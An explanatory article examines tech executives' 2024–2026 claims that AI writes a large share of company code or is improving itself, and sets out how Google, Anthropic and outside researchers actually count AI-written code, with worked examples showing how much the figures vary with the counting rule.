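# Executive claims in 2024 and 2025 that AI writes most code and has begun improving itself

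## What executives said, and how code gets written

Between October 2024 and the end of 2025, the heads of several technology companies said publicly that artificial intelligence (AI) was writing a large part of their software, or soon would be. Sundar Pichai of Google told investors in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna, 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*). In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported that forecast alongside a much lower one from IBM. In April Satya Nadella of Microsoft said AI wrote 20 to 30 percent of the code in some projects. In July Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves.

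These statements make three kinds of claim that need different tests, though news reports often presented them as successive measurements of the same thing. Pichai gave a count of present code. Checking it requires knowing which code the company credits to AI and which body of code it compares that with; until both are stated, a "share of AI-written code" has no definite meaning. Amodei made a forecast, which can be checked when its date arrives by comparing the outcome with what he said, including his hedges and the scope of the claim. In his letter, Zuckerberg claimed self-improvement, which no share of code, however high, can establish. Testing that claim requires finding out whether AI systems get better, or arrive sooner, because of work that AI did, and how much of the work people still had to do. In the strongest version of the idea, recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and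 build more capable successors, which then do the same, without people doing the work.

The table gives the main statements in order of date. Quotation marks enclose the speakers' own words.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Statement | Thing counted | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google; earnings call | AI generates "more than a quarter of all new code at Google" | New code that engineers have reviewed and accepted | Count |
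| 29 January 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta; earnings call | In 2025 it becomes possible to build an AI agent with the abilities of "around a good mid-level engineer" | Ability of an AI system | Forecast |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic; Council on Foreign Relations | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Code in general | Forecast |
| 11 March 2025 | Arvind Krishna, IBM; SXSW festival | "20-30% of the code could get written by AI" | Code in general | Forecast |
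| March 2025 | Garry Tan, Y Combinator; post on X | In a quarter of current startups, AI wrote 95 percent of the lines | Lines of code at new companies | Count |
| About April 2025 | Kevin Scott, Microsoft; 20VC podcast | AI will generate 95 percent of code within five years | Code in general | Forecast |
| 29 April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft; LlamaCon | "maybe 20, 30% of the code that is inside of our repos" | Code in some Microsoft projects | Count |
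| 29 April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta; LlamaCon | Within a year, "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI" | Development work, apparently on one family of AI models | Forecast |
| June 2025 | Marc Benioff, Salesforce; Bloomberg interview | "AI is doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce now" | Work in several job functions | Count |
| July 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta; public letter | "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves | No stated quantity | Self-improvement |
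| September 2025 | Brian Armstrong, Coinbase; online post | AI generates about 40 percent of "daily code written at Coinbase" | Code written per day | Count |

### From the editor to merged code

A company keeps its source code in repositories (the "repos" in Nadella's remark), which are shared stores that hold every file and its history. To make a change, a developer takes a working copy of the files, edits them in a code editor, and tries out the result. The developer types some of the new code and pastes some from elsewhere. Older programs that don't use AI generate routine parts, and an AI tool may supply the rest.

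Once the change seems to work, the developer submits it as a pull request, a single self-contained change proposed for review and merging. Google calls this a change list. Colleagues can see line by line what the change would add and remove. Automated tests run on it, and one or more reviewers read it, ask questions and send it back for corrections, sometimes more than once. Engineers at Microsoft say that reviewers often spend their time on syntax and inconsistent names while overlooking or putting off questions of architecture and security, and that developers struggle to provide enough context for large pull requests. After approval, the change enters the shared codebase as merged code.

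Merged code does not reach every user immediately. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*, a newsletter on the software industry, reports that Google relies heavily on automated tests, canarying (releasing a change to a small group first) and feature flags, which let a company switch new code on or off without removing it. The newsletter found the second half of Pichai's sentence, that engineers review and accept the AI's code, more interesting than the percentage. It took this to mean that a person reads all of that code before it reaches users, even with Google's automated checks.

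The share of code attributed to AI can vary a good deal depending on when and how a company counts the lines. Suppose a developer accepts 40 lines from an AI tool and types 25 more. She then deletes 15 of the AI's lines and, after a reviewer's comment, rewrites another 10 of them by hand. Before these edits, AI had produced 40 of the 65 lines, or 62 percent. The merged change has 50 lines, and the AI's share is 50 percent if the rewritten lines still count as the AI's, or 30 percent if only untouched lines count. None of these figures includes the time she spent deciding what to build or the time her colleague spent reading the code.

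### Code completion and coding agents

The main AI tool for programmers in 2024 was code completion, which suggests the next words or lines as a developer types. The developer accepts a suggestion with a keystroke or keeps typing, and so chooses what goes into the code a few lines at a time. The best-known example is GitHub Copilot, made by a Microsoft subsidiary.

With coding agents, which spread during 2025, a person instead assigns a task, such as finding and fixing the cause of a fault. The agent looks through the repository, edits the necessary files, runs the code and the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. A person then reviews the result. The agent may have written every line of the change, while the human work, which is to give the instruction and judge the result, does not appear in the code.

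At the start of 2025, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the company's AI assistant was helping engineers write code more quickly, and that Meta wanted it to begin generating code changes itself, to automate tool updates and improve the codebase (*Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call*, 2025). By 2026, Google too was moving from completion tools to systems that plan and carry out whole development tasks (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). So a share of AI-written code reported in late 2024 may not measure the same thing as one reported a year later. The earlier figure mostly reflects suggestions that people accepted as they typed, while the later one can include whole changes that people only read.

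AI is also used to review code. Just before Nadella gave his percentage, he said that use of Microsoft's code-review agents had gone up, according to the passage quoted in APH Networks' *Microsoft CEO claims 30% of its new code is written by AI*. Help with reviewing does not affect the share of code written by AI unless the reviewing tool supplies replacement lines.

### The forecasts

In his prepared remarks to investors in January, Zuckerberg said he expected 2025 to be the year when it became possible to build an AI engineering agent as capable as a good mid-level engineer, and he called this potentially one of the most important innovations in history. He was more cautious later in the call, when an analyst asked about the year's products. He did not expect to see in 2025 an AI engineer that was "extremely widely deployed, changing all of development"; the year would lay the groundwork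 for a bigger change in 2026 and beyond. He was also unsure that Meta would sell the agent any time soon, since the aim was to speed up the company's own development and AI research. His prediction for 2025 was therefore that such an agent could be built, which is hard to judge because there is no agreed test of whether an agent is as capable as a mid-level engineer.

His second forecast came on 29 April 2025 at LlamaCon, a Meta conference named after its Llama AI models. Nadella had just given Microsoft's figure and asked about Meta's. GeekWire (2025) reported that Zuckerberg had no comparable number and spoke about the future instead. According to the transcript with The Manila Times' *Meta & Microsoft CEOs discuss AI overtaking software creation* (2025), he said that Meta was focused on building an AI engineer to advance the development of Llama itself, and then that AI would do "maybe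 half the development" within the next year. The newspaper's caption described this as half of Meta's software development. In context he more probably meant work on Llama, which is how GeekWire understood him. This narrower reading makes the forecast smaller in scope but closer to a claim of self-improvement, because it is about AI developing an AI model.

Meta's internal targets used a softer measure. According to documents that Jacobs describes, certain groups had a goal of making 55 percent of their code changes "agent-assisted" in the fourth quarter of 2025. A person can still do most of the work on an agent-assisted change, and the target doesn't show what share the groups actually reached.

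Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a longer timeline, predicting that AI would generate 95 percent of code within five years, by 2030. Slashdot's *95% of Code Will Be AI-Generated Within Five Years, Microsoft CTO Says* quotes his qualification that "authorship is still going to be human". Scott expected developers to guide AI with instructions instead of writing most code directly, and he thought limited memory was holding back the AI systems of the time. His forecast is about who produces the text of the code, so it could come true at a company where engineers still decide what to build and are responsible for the outcome.

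Thomas Dohmke, then head of GitHub, estimated that agents could handle 50 percent of software engineering tasks by 2025 and 90 percent by 2028, according to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*. These figures can't be converted into shares of code, because a task may be a one-line correction or a month-long redesign.

At the SXSW festival in Austin, in the same week that Amodei forecast 90 percent in six months, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, disagreed. He expected AI to write 20 to 30 percent of code. Fore reports him as saying that some uses of automated programming were simple, but that there were as many where it made no sense. IBM Research's *AI and quantum computing* (2025) adds that he did not think a 30 percent share meant needing 30 percent fewer programmers, and that he asked what would happen if the same people could "do 30% more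 code". A 30 percent share is different from a 30 percent increase, and Krishna moved from one to the other in a single answer, but his doubt about Amodei's forecast doesn't depend on that step.

### The counts

Nadella hedged his figure with "maybe", "some of our projects" and "probably all written by software". Meta's page for the recording is *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella* (2025). Taken literally, his words describe all the code now stored in certain repositories, both old and new. Such a figure would be much more surprising for a product with decades of code behind it than for a project begun the year before. Press accounts simplified his claim. The article that APH Networks carried gave up to 30 percent of Microsoft's *new* code, while ITPro's *AWS CEO Matt Garman just said what everyone is thinking about AI* gave over 25 percent of the company's internal source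 code. According to PC Gamer, Nadella also said that results varied by programming language. He called the AI's Python "fantastic" and thought its C++ had some way to go. An average over projects therefore depends on which languages they use, and he did not name the projects.

The highest figure came from the smallest companies. Garry Tan runs Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains very young startups in batches. In March 2025 he posted that a quarter of the current batch had used AI to write 95 percent of their lines of code, as Fortune (2025) reported. He gave no figure for the other three quarters. If every startup had written the same amount of code, his statement would guarantee an AI share of at least about 24 percent across the batch (0.25 × 0.95), though the real share was presumably higher. New companies also have no old system to understand or keep running, which suits AI tools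 well. Tan told CNBC that ten people working this way could do what might once have taken 50 or 100 engineers, but the 95 percent figure does not establish that increase in output.

At Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, the reported share of code written by AI rose as the company ordered staff to use AI tools. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive, put the share at about a third in August 2025 and wanted 50 percent by the end of the quarter, according to Fortune (2025). By early September he put it at about 40 percent of daily code. The Block's *Brian Armstrong says about 40% of Coinbase’s daily code is AI-generated* (2025) also reports that he had made AI tools mandatory the month before and fired staff who did not comply. The rise may well be real, but the share reflects compliance as well as usefulness, because people who can lose their jobs for not using a tool have a reason to use it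 even where it doesn't help them.

Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business AWS, said on a podcast in August 2025 that counting the lines of code AI had written was "a silly metric", because the lines might be bad and fewer lines are often better. He was not sceptical of the tools themselves, and told the same interviewer that around 80 percent of AWS developers used AI in some way, for tests and documentation as well as for code. That figure counts everyone who uses AI at all, so it would be just as high if each of those developers used it once a week.

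Marc Benioff's figure for Salesforce, a business software company, was the least precise. He told Bloomberg that AI was doing 30 to 50 percent of the work there. Bloomberg Law's *Salesforce CEO Says 30% of Internal Work Is Handled by AI* (2025) shows that he meant whole job functions, including software engineering and customer service. The figure doesn't measure the share of code written by AI, although articles soon placed it next to Google's and Microsoft's. Salesforce sells AI agents to other businesses and presents itself as their first customer. A month later, Kahn (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass*, reported Benioff's view that the technology made people much more productive but was not reliable enough to automate jobs away entirely.

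Companies that sell AI benefit from such numbers. Goldman (2025) observed in *The new CEO flex* that investors see them as a sign of future savings and customers see them as a reason to buy. That alone does not make the figures wrong, and one analyst she consulted, Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, expected AI to change office work massively, though without mass layoffs. A bigger problem is that spokespeople for Salesforce, Google and Microsoft all declined to tell her how their companies calculated the percentages or defined the work. She could not establish whether Google's share referred to suggested lines, committed code (changes that developers have saved to the repository's history) or code in production.

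## How Google counted its AI-generated code

The engineers who build Google's coding tools had been publishing the share of the company's code written by AI since 2022, before Pichai's statement of October 2024, and they usually explained how they calculated it. Executives began giving investors a share in 2024 and have not explained how the company calculates it. The engineers' figures are fairly useful for understanding what the early public numbers measured, but much less so for the later ones.

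### From 3 percent to half of all characters

*ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, July 2022) described a code-completion tool that more than 10,000 Google developers were using in eight programming languages. Accepted suggestions supplied about 3 percent of new code, measured in characters. Those that finished the line a developer was typing supplied 2.6 percent and averaged 21 characters each, and those running over more than one line supplied 0.6 percent and averaged 73 characters.

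The tool paired a small language model with an older, rule-based program. The model read the code around the cursor and suggested what might come next. The rule-based program, which had access to the whole repository, then checked the suggestion, for example by confirming that a function existed and was getting the right number of inputs. In the Go language, about 8 percent of the model's suggestions would have stopped the program from compiling, and the check filtered out 80 percent of those. In the six weeks after the engineers added the check, the acceptance rate for single-line suggestions rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, compared with 1.3 times in languages without the check. Tabachnyk and Nikolov presumed that developers had come to trust the tool more.

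In June 2024, *AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reported that the share of code characters completed with AI help had reached 50 percent, and that developers accepted 37 percent of AI suggestions. The 50 percent figure means that developers accepted as many characters from AI as they typed by hand. According to a footnote, the denominator leaves out text that developers copied and pasted, so the figure is not a share of all the code they added.

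Nearly all of this code came from completion. Chandra and Tabachnyk call inline completion the most popular use of AI in software development. One reason they give for starting with it is that it allows "a rough measure of impact" as a percentage of characters. Google's other AI tools contributed far less at the time. A feature that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings accounted for about 2 percent of the code in the editor, and AI helped resolve a little over 8 percent of reviewers' comments.

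Code completion can supply half of the characters in a codebase without doing half of the programming. When a developer has typed the name of a function and an opening bracket, the rest of the line often follows from code already on the screen. The tool may then get credit for 40 characters that it saved the developer from typing, even though the developer had decided what the line would do before the tool suggested anything.

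### One tool, 29 percent or 71 percent

Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, give the fullest account of the measure. (An IDE is the editor, with its attached tools, in which developers write code.) They call it the "fraction of code written by ML", or FCML, where ML stands for machine learning. Let A be the number of characters in the AI suggestions that developers accepted, T the number they typed by hand, and P the number they pasted. Then:

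FCML = A / (A + T + P)

FCML without pastes = A / (A + T)

The version without pastes is the one that Google used for the 50 percent of June 2024.

Over four weeks in March 2025, accepted suggestions from Google's completion tool made up 28.7 percent of the characters developers entered when pasted text was counted, and 70.6 percent when it was not. Both figures cover the same tool, developers and weeks, so they can be combined to work out how much was typed and how much was pasted. Of every 100 characters entered, 28.7 came from accepted suggestions. Those 28.7 were 70.6 percent of the accepted and typed characters combined, so that total was 28.7 / 0.706, or 40.7. That leaves 12.0 characters typed and 59.3 pasted.

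Whether to count pasted text depends on what one wants to know. A developer who pastes may be moving a function to another file or copying an existing test to alter it, and composes no new text in either case. It therefore makes sense to leave pastes out when measuring how far AI has replaced typing, which gives 71 percent. Pastes belong in the total when measuring how much of the text going into the editor came from AI, and including them lowers the figure to 29 percent. Google could have announced either number truthfully. Neither shows how much time AI saved, and Tabachnyk and colleagues describe FCML as only a "proxy" for productivity.

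Even in the version with pastes, P includes only pastes of fewer than 1,000 characters and excludes pastes of whole files. The limit is reasonable, because one developer reorganising a large project could otherwise outweigh the typing of many others, but it also makes the AI share higher than it would be if every paste counted. Tabachnyk and colleagues don't give the volume of the excluded pastes. As a hypothetical example, if they added 50 characters for every 100 characters of all code counted, the AI share would be 19 percent instead of 28.7.

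The formula has other consequences that the paper does not discuss. An accepted suggestion apparently counts in full even if the developer deletes it a minute later, which raises the AI share. Code copied from a chatbot would count as pasted rather than AI-generated, which lowers the share. Because the measure is based on activity in the editor, it describes code before review.

### Acceptance rate

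The other number that Google's engineers track is the acceptance rate:

Acceptance rate = accepted suggestions / (accepted suggestions + rejected suggestions)

A suggestion counts as rejected only if it was visible for at least 750 milliseconds, so one that disappears sooner while someone is typing does not lower the acceptance rate. In 2022 that rate was 25 percent for single-line suggestions and 34 percent for longer ones. It was 37 percent in June 2024 and 45 percent in March 2025, when the average accepted suggestion added 62 characters, less than a full line at the common limit of 80.

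Acceptance rate measures how often developers accept the suggestions they see, not how much of their code AI writes, though news stories sometimes confuse the two. A developer who sees three suggestions in a day and accepts all of them has an acceptance rate of 100 percent but may have typed almost everything. Google's engineers wanted to raise FCML while holding the acceptance rate steady. Showing more suggestions can always raise FCML, but developers get annoyed when they keep seeing ones they don't want.

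The improvements that Tabachnyk and colleagues describe show how much the share depends on things other than the AI model's ability. Developers often type faster than the model can respond, and each keystroke changes the code it has to complete. So the engineers made the system reuse earlier suggestions. If it had suggested "Build" after the developer typed B, and the developer then typed u, it could offer "ild" without running the model again. This raised the acceptance rate by 17 percent and FCML by 41 percent, both in relative terms. Choosing better pieces of surrounding code to give the model raised FCML by another 11 percent in a randomised comparison with more than 2,500 developers in each group.

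Without these two gains, FCML in March 2025 would have been about 18 percent (28.7 / (1.41 × 1.11)), assuming the gains multiply and nothing else changed. On that rough estimate, more than a third of the AI's share came from faster display and better-chosen context, neither of which requires a more capable model.

### What Google told investors and the public

The table puts the engineers' figures and the executives' figures in one series. The March 2025 measurement did not appear in print until 2026.

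| Date | Share | Google's wording | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2.6% | "Fraction of all code added by ML" | Characters from single-line completion; treatment of pastes not stated |
| June 2024 | 50% | "50% of code characters" | Accepted AI characters as a share of accepted and typed ones; no pastes |
| October 2024 | Over 25% | "more than a quarter of all new code" | None |
| March 2025 | 28.7% | "Fraction of code written by ML" | As for June 2024, but with most pastes in the denominator |
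| April 2025 | Over 30% | "well over 30%" | Checked-in code that "involves" accepted AI suggestions |
| August 2025 | 30% | AI "helps generate 30% of new code" | None |
| October 2025 | Nearly 50% | "nearly half of all code" | None |
| February 2026 | About 50% | "written by agents, coding agents" | None |
| April 2026 | 75% | New code that is AI-generated and approved by engineers | None |

Google's figure for AI's share of its code dropped from 50 percent in June 2024 to just over half that in October, probably because the denominator changed to include pasted code. If pastes made up as large a part of developers' code in June 2024 as in March 2025, the June figure would be about 20 percent with pastes counted. If pasting instead kept the same ratio to typing, it would be about 14 percent. Under either assumption, the share then rose to more than 25 percent in October and 28.7 percent in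 March.

In his scripted October remarks, Pichai (2024) told investors that engineers reviewed and accepted the AI's code, and that this helped them "do more and move faster". In April 2025, an analyst asked him where Google made most use of generative AI internally. According to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* (2025), he recalled the earlier number as "25% of code that's checked in involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions" and said it was now well over 30 percent. Checked-in code is merged code, whereas FCML counts characters in the editor. Taken literally, "involves" would also mean that a 200-line change counted in full if the developer had accepted a single suggestion while writing it. But Pichai was speaking without a script and introduced the figure with "I think", so his exact wording doesn't establish what Google measures.

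Four months later the figure was, if anything, slightly lower. In *14 ways Googlers use AI to work smarter*, Fitzpatrick (2025) wrote that AI helped generate 30 percent of new code and that engineering velocity, Google's estimate of added engineering capacity, had risen 10 percent. In the autumn, the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, gave the share as "nearly half of all code" in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025). The public figure had thus risen about five points in the ten months to August, then almost 20 in little more than two months. The spread of coding agents at the time may explain the jump, but the August post may also have repeated an old number, or Google may have begun to count differently.

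### Whether the public figure is FCML

No public statement by Google connects the executives' figures with FCML, so any link between them is an inference. Spokespeople declined to explain the company's percentage to Goldman in 2025. *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code* (2026), an unsigned overview by the news-summary site Particle.news, reports that Google has not defined how it measures its 2026 figure of 75 percent. Tabachnyk and colleagues do not mention the publicly stated percentage.

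FCML with pastes fits Pichai's figures fairly well up to early 2025. It stood at 28.7 percent in March 2025, between the "more than a quarter" he reported in October 2024 and the "well over 30%" he reported in late April 2025. The version without pastes, at 70.6 percent, is far too high to be his number. Both times, he also spoke of people accepting AI's suggestions, which is what FCML records.

The match isn't exact, since 28.7 percent is not well over 30. Code from Google's other AI features might close the gap. By June 2024 the tool for adapting pasted code was already supplying about 2 percent, and Transform Code, which edits code on written instructions, was growing fast. Pichai's reference to checked-in code is evidence against the match, because it suggests a count taken later in the process. On balance, the early public figure was probably FCML with pastes or something close to it,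 which would mean that the code counted was mostly fragments shorter than a line.

### How agents entered the count

That reading does not apply to the figures from late 2025 onwards. FCML works for code completion because the editor can record how many characters each accepted suggestion added. The published formula has no term for edits that a coding agent makes by itself. Google must have extended or replaced the measure, but it has not said which. It also has not said whether it counts an agent's discarded drafts, or how it divides a change that an agent drafted and an engineer then reworked.

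Tabachnyk and colleagues describe Google's tools as they stood before this shift. They expect AI to move from speeding up engineers in some tasks, to carrying out whole tasks under supervision, and eventually to handling the entire development process. They place code completion and Transform Code at the start, and say that the company had not used products with agents long enough for a comparable study.

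In February 2026, in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said "agents, coding agents" wrote about half of the company's code, which engineers then reviewed. The previous October, she had attributed nearly half to AI in general. If agents alone now wrote half, code completion should have brought the AI total well above that. She was more probably using "agents" loosely to mean all of Google's AI coding tools.

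Pichai gave the 75 percent figure on 22 April 2026, at the time of Cloud Next, Google's conference for cloud customers. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, reports that the share was up from 50 percent the previous autumn. Capacity (2026) quotes him as saying "nearly" 75 percent on stage. As an example of the new way of working, he described a code migration, which moves existing software to a new language, library or platform. A system of agents divided up the planning, coordination and execution. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* adds that agents and developers together finished the migration six times faster than a year earlier. The same article cites a report that some staff at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, may use Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic, so the 75 percent may include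 code written with another company's AI. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) quotes Pichai's description of the work as "truly agentic" and calls the claimed time savings "pretty impossible to fact-check".

Migrations may well have raised the share by themselves. They tend to require many similar edits, which make up a large part of any count of lines or characters. Engineers also used to do some of this work with automatic non-AI tools, and if agents now do it instead, the AI share rises even if engineers type as much code as before.

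Readers cannot work out from the 75 percent figure how much code developers still type, as a calculation with the March 2025 mix shows. If developers had gone on accepting, typing and pasting exactly as before, and Google had added the agents' output to both A and the total, agents would have had to contribute 43 characters for every 100 entered in the editor to bring the share to 50 percent, and 185 to bring it to 75. At 75 percent, Google would be producing almost three times as much code, with its developers typing as much as before. But the share could also have reached 75 percent with the total unchanged, if agents had taken over most of what people used to enter.

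Google does not appear to have replaced the April number. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (21 October 2026) still cited it as the company's figure.

### What "reviewed by engineers" covers

Google mentions human review in most of these statements: engineers "reviewed and accepted" the code in 2024, "reviewed and approved" it in August 2025 and, by 2026, approved code that agents had written. "Reviewed" can mean that a colleague reviewed the finished change, or that a developer read a suggestion before accepting it, which Chandra and Tabachnyk also call "reviewing". Pichai's October 2024 sentence would be true even if only the developer had read the suggestion, although Google's normal process also includes a colleague's review.

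Developers need time to read the AI's suggestions, and Google's engineers try to limit that time. Chandra and Tabachnyk observed that "the code author increasingly becomes a reviewer", and they set targets for the acceptance rate so that the suggestions would be useful enough to justify the effort of reading them. When Tabachnyk and colleagues improved how Transform Code displays proposed edits, developers' reviewing time fell by 7 percent.

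An assurance that engineers reviewed the code means less when agents write it, because an engineer who approves an agent's change may be reading all of it for the first time. Code that engineers reviewed in 2026 may have had much less human involvement than code reviewed in 2024, even if the reviewers were just as careful.

### New code and all code

Several news outlets reported Pichai's figure for new code as a share of all Google's code. McKenna (2024) correctly wrote "all new code" in the text, but the headline referred to more than 25 percent of Google's code. Silicon Republic's *A quarter of Google code now generated using AI* also omitted "new" from its headline but quoted him accurately below it. Al-Sibai's *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated* made the mistake in both the headline and the text, just above the correct quotation.

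The difference between AI's share of new code and its share of all code is large for a company with decades of software. If a company with 100 million lines of code adds 10 million in a year, and AI writes a quarter of the new lines, then at the end of the year AI has written 2.5 million of 110 million lines, or a little over 2 percent.

Pichai's looser wording in April 2025 led to a wider range of interpretations. Digital Watch's *Google boosts AI in coding and cloud growth* (2025) reported that AI had helped to write more than 30 percent of all code at Google and that developers used its suggestions in nearly one of every three code changes. These are different quantities, though Pichai's remark about code that "involves" accepted suggestions is consistent with the second. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) described the 30 percent as the share of employees who accepted AI-suggested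 code, which is not what he said. Like some journalists, Ashkenazi left out the word "new", both in October 2025, when she spoke of nearly half of all code, and in February 2026, when she credited agents with about half of "our codes".

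## Counting merged code, and estimates from outside

Google's FCML counts characters in the editor, but other companies and outside researchers mostly count later in the process. Some count lines of merged code. Others count how many pull requests, or commits (saved sets of edits) inside them, carry an agent's name. The broadest counts cover all the code that people and AI produced, including scripts run once and thrown away.

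### Merged lines

To calculate AI's share of merged lines, a company needs to know whether a person or AI wrote each line. Version control, the software that keeps a repository's history, records which account last changed a line but not whether the account's owner typed it. The company therefore has to match the history against records from its AI tools.

Edits make the matching harder. In the history, a developer who renames one variable in an agent's line becomes that line's latest author, and an agent that re-indents a file becomes the latest author of every line in it, including those a person wrote. A company can accept this, credit whoever wrote the first version, or set a threshold for how much a line must change before the editor gets credit.

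Anthropic has published more about how it counts AI-written code than Google has. In a footnote to *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company explains that its figure of more than 80 percent is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to its model Claude. The attribution system has gaps, and any line it cannot trace to Claude counts as not Claude's. The lines counted as not Claude's also include auto-generated code and other material that no person typed either. Anthropic correctly calls the figure conservative for these two reasons. For example, if Claude wrote 80 of every 100 merged lines and older, non-AI generators produced 10, Claude's share of the code written by either a person or an AI would be 80 out of 90, or 89 percent.

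The footnote does not cover lines that Claude drafted and an engineer then changed. It also does not mention tests or code migrations, which Anthropic probably counts like any other merged lines.

### Commits and pull requests

Coding agents often leave marks that identify their work, which code completion never does. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these marks. Many agents add a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message, and a few appear as the commit's author. Others include their name in the name of the branch, the working copy from which a pull request comes. Anyone can search public repositories for these marks.

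A mark applies to the whole commit or pull request. If an agent drafts 300 lines and a developer rewrites 250 of them before saving, the commit still counts as the agent's. A developer can also write the code herself and ask the agent to save it, and the agent may sign as co-author. Robbes and colleagues point out that a commit shows only the end result, not how closely a person supervised or edited the work.

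Many commits made with agents also carry no mark. Developers can switch signing off, and some projects contain instructions telling agents never to sign. Robbes and colleagues found no marked commits in more than 40 percent of the projects that showed traces of an agent.

These counts don't measure the size of a change. A migration that changes 10,000 lines counts once if the agent submits it as one pull request and 200 times if the agent splits it into 200. The total can also include or exclude pull requests from ordinary bots, such as those that update a project's outside libraries.

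### All the code produced

Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90 percent or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code, according to the same footnote. In October 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a similar distinction in its post *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It guessed that AI was writing around half of merged lines, but closer to 90 percent of all code that was of any use.

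The broad count is the hardest to check. A script that someone runs once and deletes leaves nothing in the repository, so the company would need complete records of what its AI tools produced and what people typed. It would also have to decide what counts as code. Redwood Research proposed excluding code that AI systems produce while they are being trained, as well as synthetic data (artificial examples made for training). Its proposal would include any work of a kind that employees sometimes do, even if nobody would have done it without AI.

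### One week's work under five rules

These rules can give very different results. In a hypothetical week, an engineer spends three days finding and fixing two faults and the other two days on everything else.

| Work | Lines | Who or what wrote them | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fault fixes | 40 | Engineer, by hand | 2, unmarked |
| Small improvement | 60 | Engineer 20, code completion 40 | 1, unmarked |
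| New feature | 300 | Agent 200, engineer 100 (rewriting the agent's draft) | 1, with agent's mark |
| Interface file | 400 | Older, non-AI generator | 1, unmarked |
| Scripts to analyse logs, run once and deleted | 3,000 | Agent | None |

She merges 800 lines in five pull requests. AI wrote 240 of those lines, she wrote 160, and the generator wrote 400.

| Rule | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
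| Pull requests with an agent's mark | 1 / 5 | 20% |
| AI's lines among all merged lines | 240 / 800 | 30% |
| The same, leaving out the generated file | 240 / 400 | 60% |
| All lines in marked pull requests, leaving out the generated file | 300 / 400 | 75% |
| AI's lines among all code produced, leaving out the generated file | 3,240 / 3,400 | 95% |

Anthropic's rule is closest to the one that gives 30 percent. If its system failed to trace the 40 lines from code completion, the result would be 25 percent. The fault fixes, which took most of her week, make up 5 percent of the merged lines and about 1 percent of everything in the last row. Had she skipped the scripts, a difference of perhaps an hour's work, the broadest share would have dropped from 95 percent to 60 percent without any change to the code she merged.

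### Recognising AI code by its style

Researchers without access to company records can try to identify AI-written code from the text itself. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to do this for Python functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. For human examples, they used functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and added some from later collections of programming problems. To get AI versions, they had one language model describe each function in English and a second write new code from the description.

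The resulting classifier scored 0.96 on functions it had not met in training, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one AI function and one human function, in other words, it would pick out the AI's 96 percent of the time. Daniotti and colleagues then corrected the overall count for its mistakes:

AI share = (d − f) / (t − f)

Here d is the fraction of all functions that the classifier flags as AI-written, t is the fraction of AI-written functions that it flags correctly, and f is the fraction of human-written functions that it flags by mistake. If, hypothetically, t were 90 percent, f were 10 percent and d were 33 percent, the true share of AI-written functions would be about 29 percent.

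The study counted a function only if a commit changed more than 80 percent of its lines, which leaves out small corrections. If a developer had reworked an AI draft, the classifier labeled the reworked version. It had only two categories, so output from an older code generator had to be assigned to one of them.

The final version, which Daniotti and colleagues (2026) published in *Science*, covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers from 2019 to 2024. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29 percent of Python functions in code from developers in the United States, 23 to 24 percent in Germany and France, and 20 percent in India. The first version gave 15.4 percent for Russia and 11.7 percent for China. The Chinese figure is less certain because many programmers there use a platform other than GitHub.

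The researchers also compared the same developers at different times. Moving from no AI use to 29 percent was associated with 3.6 percent more commits per quarter. Senior developers accounted for the whole increase, with 6.2 percent more commits. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant change, although the newest arrivals on GitHub used AI for 37 percent of their code and the most experienced for only 27 percent. The comparison was observational, and a developer might use more AI in a quarter that was going to be busy anyway. But errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make the estimated effect too small. The study did not examine the quality of the code.

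Daniotti and colleagues note that 29 percent is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have claimed, and they take this as a sign that their result applies beyond open-source Python. The agreement is weak evidence because they counted whole functions, while the companies have not explained what they count. At Google, the share could more than double depending only on how pasted text is counted. Their data also end just before coding agents spread.

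### Counting agents' marks on GitHub

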